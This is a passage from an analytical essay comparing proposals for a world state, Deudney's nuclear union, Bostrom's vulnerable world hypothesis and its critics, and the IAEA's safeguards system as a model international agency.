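- a monopoly of force, meaning that those who control organised violence cannot decide on its use independently of one another;
- legitimacy, meaning that its subjects regard this power as rightful;
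- sovereignty, the exclusive right to enforce the law;
- the ability to act as a single agent, which rests on its members' sense of being a "we".

For the present world to acquire these features, states would have to stop seeing one another as physical threats, treat an attack on any of them as an attack on all, and accept binding decisions about the use of force. Wendt thinks "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers" would keep looser systems from lasting.

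Wendt does not think that nuclear danger alone will bring about a world state, and his reasons are a problem for Craig's argument. One comes from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. In Hobbes's state of nature, a person might kill a rival and survive, but a state that attacks a nuclear power can expect to be destroyed in return. Fear of retaliation makes the situation bearable, and states may prefer living with it to giving up their sovereignty, as both superpowers did in the Cold War.

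Wendt's other reason is that Hobbes explained why people should obey an existing government, but not how they could form one. Before a government exists, people cannot trust one another to keep their bargain because no one can enforce it. Even if they set up a common force, its armed members may fear one another, and no higher force can reassure them. The claim that everyone would be safer under a world state therefore does not explain how states that fear one another would form one.

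Wendt fills the gap with an idea from the German philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to recognise them as having rights and standing, and will sometimes die for this. A master can force a slave to show respect, but it is worth little to him because he does not think the slave's opinion counts. The slave also resists when he can. Unequal recognition is therefore hard to maintain and unsatisfying, and only mutual recognition is stable in the long run.

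Applied to states, this means that conquest cannot produce a lasting world state, since peoples whom the conqueror does not recognise will try to break away. Sovereignty does not end the struggle either, because a sovereign state may still decide to kill foreigners who have no say in the decision. Meanwhile, rivalry drives states to invent better weapons, which make war more destructive. Wendt expects these two pressures to lead, with setbacks, to recognised sovereignty, then collective security, and finally a world state. He guesses that this will take 100 to 200 years.

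Wendt (2015), in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, later added a moral pressure toward a world state. Supporters of democracy believe that power should answer to the people it affects, yet the Iraqis whom the American invasion of 2003 killed or ruined had no recourse against the government that ordered it. Wendt expects democracies to find this contradiction harder to defend as more countries become democratic. The small world state he has in mind would control organised violence and could leave education and most taxation to existing countries.

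Wendt's main historical evidence is an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has about 200 today. In the 2015 talk he moved the earlier date back to 5,000 years ago. The decline is large, but it stopped in the twentieth century, when decolonisation added new states. He counts this as support for his theory, since the new states were winning recognition. But if both mergers and break-ups support the theory, it is hard to say what would count against it.

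He also pointed out in 2015 that the great powers increasingly asked the United Nations to authorise the use of force, and said that almost everyone now regarded conquest as illegitimate. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 went against both trends. Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that calling a world state inevitable conflicts with constructivism, Wendt's own school, which holds that people make and remake their institutions. Lewis-Jones quotes Shannon's complaint that talk of inevitability distracts from what people would have to do to make a world state possible.

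Even if Wendt is right that a world state will form, at a yearly risk of 1% a nuclear war would probably happen first. The chance is 63% if the world state takes a century to form and 87% if it takes two.

### Why Craig wants all the weapons in one place

Craig takes his definition of a world state from Wendt but makes it stricter. Wendt would let countries keep armies under a common authority, but Craig insists that the world state take possession of every nuclear weapon and be strong enough to stop anyone from building more. He says it must have a monopoly over "war-making weaponry". He leaves the state's legitimacy and political structure for others to work out.

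Craig's reason is that a government cannot enforce its laws on a subject that can destroy it. Suppose a world government without this monopoly ordered Russia to withdraw from a neighbour's territory and Russia refused. The government could either give way, which would show every other state that it too could ignore the law, or fight a nuclear power. Craig expects one of these to happen eventually, and either would bring back the situation the government was meant to end.

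He does not explain at length why conventional weapons must go too. One plausible reason is that a state with a large conventional army could keep inspectors out of a suspected bomb factory until it finished the bomb.

The monopoly would be hard to secure. Craig himself says that nuclear missiles are easy to hide and that even a few would be decisive. A world police force could search more places than any treaty inspector, but it could never be certain that it had found everything. Craig praises the American commanders of 1946 for rejecting even a 99% guarantee, and his own world state would fail by that standard. It could offer better odds than an agency, but whether the improvement is worth the danger of tyranny, which Craig admits is real, depends on how large it is.

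### Deudney's nuclear union

Deudney agrees that nuclear weapons have made anarchy intolerable, but he denies that a state is the only alternative. In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future* (2016), he explained that the two usual ways of forming a larger state are no longer available. One was conquest by a group strong enough to subdue its neighbours, but now even a weak nuclear power can destroy a would-be conqueror. The other was for groups to unite against a common enemy, which the human race as a whole does not have.

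The lack of a common enemy also supports Deudney's argument, because a world government could do without much of what makes a state dangerous. A government that expects attack wants a large army, taxes to pay for it, secrets, and a leader who can decide quickly. Rulers have used foreign threats, real or invented, to justify conscription, martial law and the suppression of dissent. Nuclear weapons have concentrated power further, since missiles that arrive within an hour leave the decision about how to respond to one person and a few advisers. A world government would have nobody outside to fight, at least until people settle in space, so its founders could leave out the army and the supreme commander from the start.

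This reasoning overlooks threats from within. A world government would have no foreign enemies, but one of its members could secretly rebuild the bomb. Governments facing rebellion also centralise power and spy on their citizens. Deudney's design has to deal with such a member without creating the kind of force that governments normally use to do so.

He proposes a "nuclear union" designed to avoid both hierarchy and anarchy. No member could possess deployed nuclear weapons, and the union's own bodies would have almost no armed force. Its measures fall into four groups.

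The most important measures concern the uranium and plutonium fit for weapons. All of it would roughly fill a high-school basketball gymnasium, and it gives off radiation that instruments can detect. States would declare all of it, stop producing plutonium and cut back on enrichment. They would then dismantle their deployed weapons and keep a "recessed deterrent", the ability to reassemble weapons at heavily fortified sites. Every member state would have similar sites, with air and missile defences, and members would monitor one another's sites.

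Other measures would slow the invention of new weapons. States would publish the results of weapons tests, or test only in cooperation with everyone else, and would open their laboratories to one another, as Niels Bohr suggested early in the nuclear age. Deudney's model is the Antarctic Treaty, which combines disarmament with open science and visits at short notice. He also wants states to consider abolishing ballistic missiles, since most of what people call nuclear arms control has controlled the vehicles that carry the weapons.

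The time gained would allow for political changes. Several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use a nuclear weapon. His interviewer describes one version in which a global agency would hold part of the launch codes. Each country would write matching limits into its own constitution. Leaders would lose part of their immunity, and courts with universal jurisdiction could try them for violations.

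Finally, schools would teach what nuclear weapons do, and leaders would gather to swear loyalty to the union. Deudney also suggests occasionally setting off a nuclear bomb in a remote place, with the people responsible for nuclear decisions sitting at the minimum safe distance.

The recessed deterrent is his answer to the fact that nobody can disinvent the bomb. If one state starts to rebuild, the others can do the same, so it gains little by going first. This works well against a state that starts from nothing. Suppose rebuilding takes any state 90 days, and the others notice after 20 days and start rebuilding too. The first state then has the only bombs for about 20 days, and the others have had 70 days' warning before its first bomb is ready.

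Deudney's proposal works much less well against a state that has kept some warheads hidden. That state would have bombs on the first day of a crisis, while its rivals would need 90 days to rebuild theirs. Deudney wants to lengthen the time between deciding to use a nuclear weapon and having one, but if rebuilding took a year, the state with hidden warheads would have a monopoly for a year. The fortified sites might deny it an easy victory in the meantime, if their defences held. This is the strongest reason for Craig's worry, and it means the union would depend heavily on a reliable count of existing warheads.

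Deudney's views have also changed. In his 2007 book *Bounding Power*, as quoted by Craig, he called for a "fully republican, world federal government". By 2024 he wanted the union to be "confederal, not federal", with an explicit right to withdraw. Such a union would be an international agency, however demanding its rules. If a great power withdrew, the others would still depend on deterrence from their own recessed weapons, though it would be slower and probably safer.

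An essay from the World Government Research Network suggests that much of this dispute over names is unhelpful, because institutions can have the features of a state to different degrees. Deudney's union would have courts, criminal law and common standards of policing, but no army and no final commander. The practical question is who would arrest a president who ordered nuclear weapons rebuilt. Deudney does not want a general enforcer, so the president's own police would presumably have to make the arrest.

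### Would Deudney's order be American rule?

Craig's main objection is that Deudney's order would in practice be a Pax Americana. Craig thinks only the United States could set it up and detect cheating. Deudney had also called for American leadership and the "worldwide triumph of the liberal vision" in a 2012 paper with the political scientist G. John Ikenberry. Craig argues that China and Russia would refuse to disarm under such a regime, as Stalin had in 1946. He is sure that the United States would not disarm either if Russian and Chinese officials ran the regime.

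If those powers stayed out, the liberal members would need armies and nuclear weapons to protect themselves from them, and the union would become another armed alliance. Craig considers two ways to bring the others in. The West could wait for them to become liberal, but they might never do so, and waiting is inconsistent with calling the problem urgent. Or the United States could seek enough nuclear superiority to coerce them, which would risk the war the union is meant to prevent and, if it succeeded, produce a hierarchy ruled from Washington.

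In a 2019 article that Lewis-Jones quotes, Deudney answered that all states want to survive, whatever their ideology, and are "far more likely" to accept verified mutual reductions than to create a central body and give it decisive military power. He concedes that existing national security policies will probably prevail over both options.

Deudney's best historical evidence is Mikhail Gorbachev, who led a communist state, the most heavily armed in the world, when he proposed to eliminate nuclear weapons and strengthen the United Nations. He and Ronald Reagan then agreed on far-reaching treaties without any authority above them, so illiberal powers do not always refuse such agreements. But Gorbachev was liberalising his country at the time, so Craig could fairly cite the case as well, and much of what the two leaders agreed has since collapsed. Deudney attributes this partly to American withdrawals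 from the treaties, which suggests that a liberal power can be an unreliable member too.

The charge of American rule also applies to Craig's own world state. Deudney's union would let every state keep its own army and leave if it chose, while Craig's world state would allow neither. The more power an institution has, the more it matters who controls it, so a government that refused the union because it feared American control would have stronger reasons to refuse the world state. Craig accepts that no great power will submit to a state that one of its rivals dominates. His solution is a compromise among the great powers, driven by a shared fear of extinction. They would have to agree on who would command the weapons afterwards, and Craig does not say who that would be.

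A better version of his objection does not depend on American leadership. Deudney's safeguards operate inside countries. Requiring several authorities to approve a launch achieves nothing if one ruler appoints and can dismiss them all, and a court cannot restrain a leader whom the local police will never arrest. The union therefore needs members with fairly independent officials and judges, which dictatorships lack. Even if Deudney drops the demand for a liberal world order from his programme, his design still requires much of one.

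Craig also claims that "an incomplete nuclear order is no order at all", but this does not hold over the next few generations. If a partial agreement cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.2%, the risk over a century would fall from 63% to 18%, a large gain for anyone alive now or soon. Over a thousand years, however, even a yearly risk of 0.2% produces a total risk of 86%, and Craig is thinking of safety "between now and the death of the sun", a phrase he borrows from the novelist Martin Amis. Someone who mainly wants to get through this century has good reason to prefer Deudney's gradual steps, which might also allow time for a more complete arrangement.

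### Common security among great powers

Lewis-Jones thinks both sides have left something out, and asks why, if nuclear war threatens every state's survival, that threat has not already pushed states into a world state or a nuclear union. Lewis-Jones proposes that besides physical safety, states want a stable sense of who they are, which scholars call ontological security. A country can become attached to being a nuclear power with a familiar enemy, and may keep up a dangerous routine because the routine confirms its identity. Lewis-Jones cites NATO's declaration that it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist.

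The theory is plausible, but the NATO example gives it little support. An alliance that simply feared being the only one to disarm would say the same thing. Telling the two explanations apart would require a case in which a state could have disarmed safely and still refused, and Lewis-Jones does not offer one.

The remedy is a "common security" order to replace the American-led one. The great powers would seek safety with their adversaries instead of against them, and would recognise one another's equal rights to survival, security and sovereign status. They would keep their positions in the world but give up their nuclear weapons. This answers the charge of American rule better than anything in Deudney's scheme, because China and Russia would join as equals and would not have to become liberal first.

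It does much less to address cheating. The great powers would still be sovereign, and Lewis-Jones describes no inspectorate, recessed arsenal or common force that would reassure each of them that the others had really disarmed. They would have to rely mostly on mutual trust. Lewis-Jones suggests that disarmament would itself help build that trust, since unarmed powers are less frightening, but somebody would have to disarm before the trust existed. Morgenthau faced the same difficulty in 1960, when he concluded that the rivals would have to settle their contest for power before they could disarm.

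## The argument from technologies not yet invented

Only nine states have nuclear weapons, largely because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Craig, Deudney and Wendt could therefore treat the danger as a matter of restraining a few governments. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, asks what would have happened if bombs had been easy to make. He wants to know how the world would cope with a future technology that was as destructive as a nuclear bomb but easy to make.

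The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody yet knew that nuclear bombs would be hard to make. In Bostrom's alternative history, Szilard realises that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. He wants other physicists to stop publishing, but he cannot tell them why without spreading the secret. If a government closes the physics departments, the excluded students will wonder why, and some will work it out. Once cities start to blow up, governments can confiscate glass and batteries, but some people will have hidden theirs. Bostrom's optimistic ending is a world without electricity or glass, under constant police surveillance.

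### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is, loosely, that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated exactly, it is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

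- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

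The second feature is roughly what scholars of international relations call anarchy, except that Bostrom treats it as a matter of degree. The first feature extends the idea to conditions within states. Even a well-run country has some murders, and civilization survives them because a murderer can usually kill only a few people.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity, and world output fell by 15% or less in the Great Depression. He deliberately set the threshold below extinction, but high enough that preventing the damage would outweigh reasonable objections to much stronger policing or a world government. He thinks people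 who value privacy or national independence would give up a good deal of either to avoid such a loss.

He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Easy nuclear bombs are what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilization with it. A technology can be harder to use and still qualify if each attack does more damage. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen in that year that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom would expect civilization to last only a few years.

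In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors with ordinary motives have an incentive to cause the devastation. Bostrom's example is a safe first strike. Both superpowers in the Cold War had missile submarines that could survive a surprise attack and retaliate. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first would have escaped almost unharmed, and each side would have been afraid to wait. Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligence could create a real vulnerability of this type. The leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it was safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless.

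In Type 2b, a great many actors each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money or convenience. Bostrom imagines a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one, so that the same emissions would heat the planet by 15 or 20°C.

Type 0 is a pure accident. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test of a hydrogen bomb, American scientists expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. In Bostrom's example, physicists make a similar mistake and their experiment turns the Earth into an exotic substance called strange matter. Physicists have calculated that the chance of this is negligible, but their calculation might be wrong. An accident counts as Type 0 only if the people responsible would have gone ahead even without rivals to beat.

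### Policing, authority over states, or both

Bostrom considers whether milder measures could make a vulnerable world safe. Stopping all invention would be unrealistic and ruinous. Delaying the most dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones would help, but mostly by giving the world more time. Changing people's motives would do surprisingly little about Type 1. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would lower that risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. It might take one or many thousands, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers lowers it by only 0.3 of a power of ten, which removes 10% of the risk if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten and 5% if it covers six.

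He concludes that a general solution would need extremely effective policing inside states and strong governance above them. The different types need different proportions of the two.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who does the damage | Does policing inside states help? | Does authority over states help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nuclear bombs | A few people with extreme motives | Yes, it is essential | Yes, if any state refuses to police its people |
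| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | Very little; it could make things worse | Yes, it is essential |
| 2b | Worse global warming | Huge numbers of ordinary people | Usually no more than ordinary law enforcement | Yes, it can compel states that free-ride |
| 0 | A disastrous physics experiment | Careful people who make a mistake | Very little | Only if the authority is more cautious than states are |

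Policing could worsen a Type-2a vulnerability because a government with firmer control of its people can fight harder. The bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Neither policing nor world government would largely solve Type-0 vulnerabilities, since a world government could approve the fatal experiment as easily as a national one.

An engineered pathogen could require both remedies. Suppose one release could kill billions, and every government but one watches its laboratories and citizens closely enough to prevent it. The remaining government refuses because its constitution protects privacy. Bostrom compares that country, even if it is otherwise well governed, to a failed state that shelters pirates, and says the rest of the world could not accept its refusal.

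### One person in a million

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. The threat of punishment will not deter them, so the police have to catch them before they act.

How effective the police must be depends on the weapon. If each attacker could kill 500,000 people, the police would need to stop about 70% of the 8,000 attackers to keep deaths below 1.2 billion, and more than that to save the world economy. If a single attack could kill billions, they would need to stop every attacker. To have a 90% chance of doing so, they could miss no more than about one attempt in 76,000. A country of ten million people would have about ten such attackers, so if one small country lacked this kind of policing, an attack could succeed even if every other country stopped all of its own attackers.

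Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what such reliability might require, and he gives its parts deliberately Orwellian names. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything they record to a computer. AI looks for suspicious activity and alerts a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police.

Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if it cost $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that comes to $1.1 trillion a year. States spent more than twice that on their armed forces in 2023, according to the figure Jebari and Adler cite. The $140 is an assumption about future prices, but governments could afford the system in an emergency even at several times that price.

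False alarms might be harder to tolerate. Bostrom thinks that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would allow 800,000 innocent prisoners, so the system could wrongly condemn at most one innocent person in 10,000. If it condemned one in 1,000, it would imprison 8 million innocent people.

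### What Bostrom concludes

Bostrom concludes only that the hypothesis gives us a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. For example, if that probability is 10% and stronger institutions would avert half of the devastation that would otherwise follow, they would lower the chance of devastation by about 5 percentage points.

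Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that a world government could become a single point of failure. Even a surveillance system kept in reserve might fall into the wrong hands, so he suggests designing it to work only with the permission of several independent parties. Readers often miss that he does not say whether the gain in safety is worth these risks. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay critical of Bostrom, objected that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for a biological black ball that could kill billions. This slightly understates his claim. Bostrom does say that a general capacity to deal with Type-1 inventions would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, though he doesn't say that humanity should therefore build that capacity.

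### A treaty or a world-level institution?

Bostrom wants global governance that can protect vital security interests even when states have strong incentives to break agreements or refuse to sign them. Read literally, this requirement rules out every treaty that leaves states free to stay out. A world federation could meet it without becoming a world state, since it would need power over only a few matters, such as weapons of mass destruction and the most dangerous research. Bostrom adds that, for the purposes of his hypothesis, a single superpower would also be enough if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

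A treaty might still be enough for some vulnerabilities. The Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, dealt with a mild Type-2b problem, and Bostrom acknowledges its success. Damage of this kind builds up slowly, so the world can tolerate a few cheats while it puts pressure on them.

A treaty can also work where a dangerous technology depends on something scarce, as atomic energy depended on uranium in 1946. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (Hughes, 2008) proposed licensing the people who use such machines and tracking each machine by GPS, because satellites could not find a biological weapons laboratory that might fit in one room. If only a few countries can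 build the machines, an agreement among them could impose conditions on every buyer, including buyers in countries outside the agreement.

This leaves technologies that need nothing scarce, where one state outside the treaty can be enough for disaster, and weapons that give a decisive advantage to whoever builds them first, where a state can leave the treaty once it is ready to strike. For these technologies, Bostrom's reasoning does lead to a world-level institution, or to a dominant power that does the same job without anyone's consent. The argument for such an institution is therefore weaker than the argument for the hypothesis itself, because it depends on a black ball being one of these two kinds.

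### Extinction and the "time of perils"

Jebari and Adler reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They ask whether humanity is in a "time of perils", a few centuries of unusually high extinction risk followed by permanently low risk. Many writers on extinction assume it is, but the philosopher David Thorstad complained that hardly anyone had explained why the risk should fall. Jebari and Adler answer that a world system of governance will probably emerge and lower the risk in three ways.

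It would make war between great powers less likely. They think only such a war would involve enough nuclear weapons to threaten human survival, and that a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan with their present arsenals probably would not.

A world-level institution would also end the military rivalry that leads states to build dangerous technologies carelessly. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax. Jebari and Adler expect a similar neglect of safety in an AI arms race.

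Finally, it would help states cooperate, and not only by penalising free riders. The astronomer Carl Sagan feared that a system for deflecting asteroids would add to the danger unless the world had institutions that nations could trust. Peace would also free some of the money now spent on armed forces, although Jebari and Adler admit governments might not use it to reduce other risks.

Thorstad had already argued that world unity would not help enough. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason to protect humanity as the US government already has. Jebari and Adler reply that the benefit comes from removing the rivalry between states, not from making leaders care more. This is a good reply for war and arms races, but it is weaker for natural dangers such as supervolcanoes, where neglect matters more than rivalry.

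Jebari and Adler have more trouble showing that such a system is coming and would last. They note that theorists from several schools, including Wendt, expect it, and that trade rose from about 25% of world output in 1972 to 63% in 2022 while international institutions multiplied. But trade also grew quickly in the decades before the First World War. The political scientist John Mearsheimer objects that institutions only reflect the interests of powerful states, which will not entrust their security to an institution, and that oceans prevent any state from conquering the world. Jebari and Adler answer that modern technology has made oceans less of a barrier, but they mostly leave others to answer the objection about institutions, which is the more damaging one if the system is to emerge peacefully.

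Their system would also do little to stop the lone attackers Bostrom describes. Jebari and Adler consider terrorism too small to threaten extinction. That is reasonable with today's weapons, but a Type-1 black ball would by definition change that. Ending great-power rivalry might slow the discovery of such a technology, but it would not by itself stop an individual from using it.

### Is the world becoming more vulnerable?

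The economist Robin Hanson doubts that individuals and small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), his reply to an early version of the paper, he says that many people in technology make this claim about guns, bombs, poisons, germs and hacking, but that he has yet to see anyone show the trend in data. He later cited two others in support. The technology writer Kevin Kelly thought that a person working alone could kill no more people in 2012 than 200 or 2,000 years earlier. The researcher Anders Sandberg compared weapons on an index of lethality and found that nuclear bombs and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and that heavier weapons needed large support teams.

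Bostrom's hypothesis does not depend on such a trend, because one discovery could break any pattern. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral Leahy, who later advised Baruch, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, but his experience misled him because the bomb worked on a different principle from ordinary explosives.

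The hypothesis is very hard to test if no past record can count against it. Nielsen, a physicist, concedes this, since the hypothesis concerns every technology that humanity might ever invent. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", that such ruinous capabilities are extremely unlikely ever to appear, which he says many technology enthusiasts accept as obvious without arguing for it. Hanson's missing trend is some evidence that a Type-1 black ball is not close, but it is much weaker evidence about the next two centuries and almost none about Type 2a, where the attackers are states.

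Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". Some extreme but unlikely disasters can be used to argue for more government, and others, such as a permanent tyranny, for less. Whether Bostrom's reason for global governance outweighs the reason against it depends on how likely each kind of disaster is, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either probability.

### Liberty and faster progress

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that open and rapid invention can protect humanity better than control can. The essay assumes that every black ball has an antidote. Better vaccines, for example, could be an antidote to engineered diseases. If people draw one ball at a time from an urn that holds a black ball and its antidote, the black ball comes first half the time. If they draw both together, the antidote always arrives in time. More inventors working at once should therefore make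 the world safer.

Faster research should help in the same way. Suppose an antidote arrives ten years after a black ball, and each year in between carries a 5% chance of disaster. The chance of disaster before the antidote arrives is 40%. If all research goes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to five years and the chance falls to 23%.

Both calculations assume that an antidote is possible and that people can use it as soon as they invent it. Bostrom accepts that for some technologies attack may always be easier than defence, in which case faster progress only makes the disaster happen sooner. Even when an antidote is possible, testing and producing it may take longer than inventing it. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took most of the year. And if Bostrom is right that there might be only hours or days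 of warning, doubling the speed of research would make little difference.

The essay also argues that if the world banned a cheaper way of enriching uranium with lasers, companies such as GE and Hitachi would obey but North Korea might not, so the ban would mainly stop peaceful users. This is a good objection to a treaty whose members were never the problem. It is weaker against a world-level institution, which would have authority over North Korea too. The essay rejects that remedy on the grounds that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. But it does support a moderate increase in international policing of the riskiest technologies, citing the agreements and monitoring that have restrained nuclear weapons, and this position is close to that of the defenders of international agencies.

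### Finding the black balls in advance

The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom makes invention look too random. A driver whose car breaks down does not have to monitor every part, because a mechanic knows roughly how the parts fit together and which ones tend to fail. He wants researchers to make a similar map of possible technologies, showing which discoveries lead to which others, so that governments can identify black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. He expects critics to call this far too complex, and replies that people have wrongly declared many technical projects impossible.

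A partial map would be useful, particularly in fields like biology where researchers can already foresee some dangers. But it would also show attackers where to look, and Bostrom warns that even studying risks can spread dangerous information. The world would also still need some way to enforce bans on dangerous research. If the map showed that one line of research led to a safe first strike, every major power would have a reason to forbid the others from pursuing it while pursuing it in secret itself.

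Ćirković also proposes reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilization. He suggests that totalitarian rule creates a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual, so heavy surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. His main evidence is the novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, and he does not estimate the effect's size. Doubling the residual would raise the Type-1 risk only slightly, just as halving it would do little to lower the risk. The effect would matter more if surveillance multiplied the residual many times over.

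Ćirković presents both ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies. He also defends Bostrom against *Existential security* (2023), in which Hobson and Corry criticize the hypothesis as an uncritical embrace of security thinking. They fear that emergency powers exercised on behalf of the species would end up serving "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". Ćirković replies that Bostrom's measures are only as drastic as the threat requires. That may settle how much power the protectors should have, but Hobson and Corry also ask who the protectors would be, which is a reasonable question because Bostrom is willing to accept a single dominant superpower.

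## The International Atomic Energy Agency as the working model

People who want an international agency for a dangerous technology usually have the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind. It has inspected nuclear plants for more than sixty years, so there is a long record to judge it by. It only inspects, so it is much weaker than the Authority that the United States proposed in 1946.

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, and its statute came into force in 1957. The statute requires the agency to spread civil nuclear technology and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help for a military purpose. These tasks can conflict. The Heritage Foundation's *Controlling the Bomb* complains that the agency's technical assistance can inadvertently help a secret weapons programme.

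A little of the 1946 plan survives in the statute. The agency may run its own plants and store nuclear material for its members, and in some projects it may require them to deposit surplus plutonium with it. Governments have hardly used these provisions, preferring to keep their own material. The agency must respect their "sovereign rights", and any member can leave by giving written notice.

### The bargain of 1968

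A state accepts inspectors under the agency's statute alone only if it asks for the agency's help or volunteers. The general duty to accept them came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China qualify. They promise not to help anyone else get nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material.

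In return, these members keep an "inalienable right" to civil nuclear energy, and those with the technology agree to share it. Every member also promises to negotiate "in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and North Korea left it, so the world has nine nuclear powers, of which the treaty recognises five. The agency visits countries with nuclear weapons but sees little of what matters there. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's findings for that year covered selected facilities in the five recognised powers and particular items in India, Israel and Pakistan.

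A state may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. While it remains a party, it may enrich uranium and separate plutonium under inspection. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 had judged this arrangement unworkable.

### How much material, and how soon

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity". The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear ...". This amount includes material lost in manufacture, so a finished bomb can contain less. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

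The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, assuming the state has already built and tested everything else. These estimates guide its goals for how quickly it should detect a theft. The goals below come from the IAEA's 2001 glossary, and the agency may relax them for a state once it is convinced that nothing is hidden there.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for detection |
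|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Metal of highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more) | 25 kg of U-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Pure compounds of either | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 75 kg of U-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The uranium figures count only the U-235. Fuel for a power station might contain 4% U-235, so a significant quantity of that fuel would weigh nearly two tonnes.

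A state could turn the most dangerous materials into bomb parts in less than a month. If a government removed plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection, it could finish the parts two or three weeks before the next one. The goals limit how long a removal can go unnoticed, but they do not guarantee a warning in time.

### A case, step by step

Suppose a state without nuclear weapons runs a factory that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. The state first declares the factory's design, the material it holds and how that material moves through it. The agency uses this to decide where to measure.

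The operator then keeps accounts, much as a bank does. If the factory starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 1,600 kg and ships 1,500 kg, it should have 500 kg left. If the inspectors find only 490 kg, 10 kg is unaccounted for. That doesn't necessarily mean someone stole it, because plutonium sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error.

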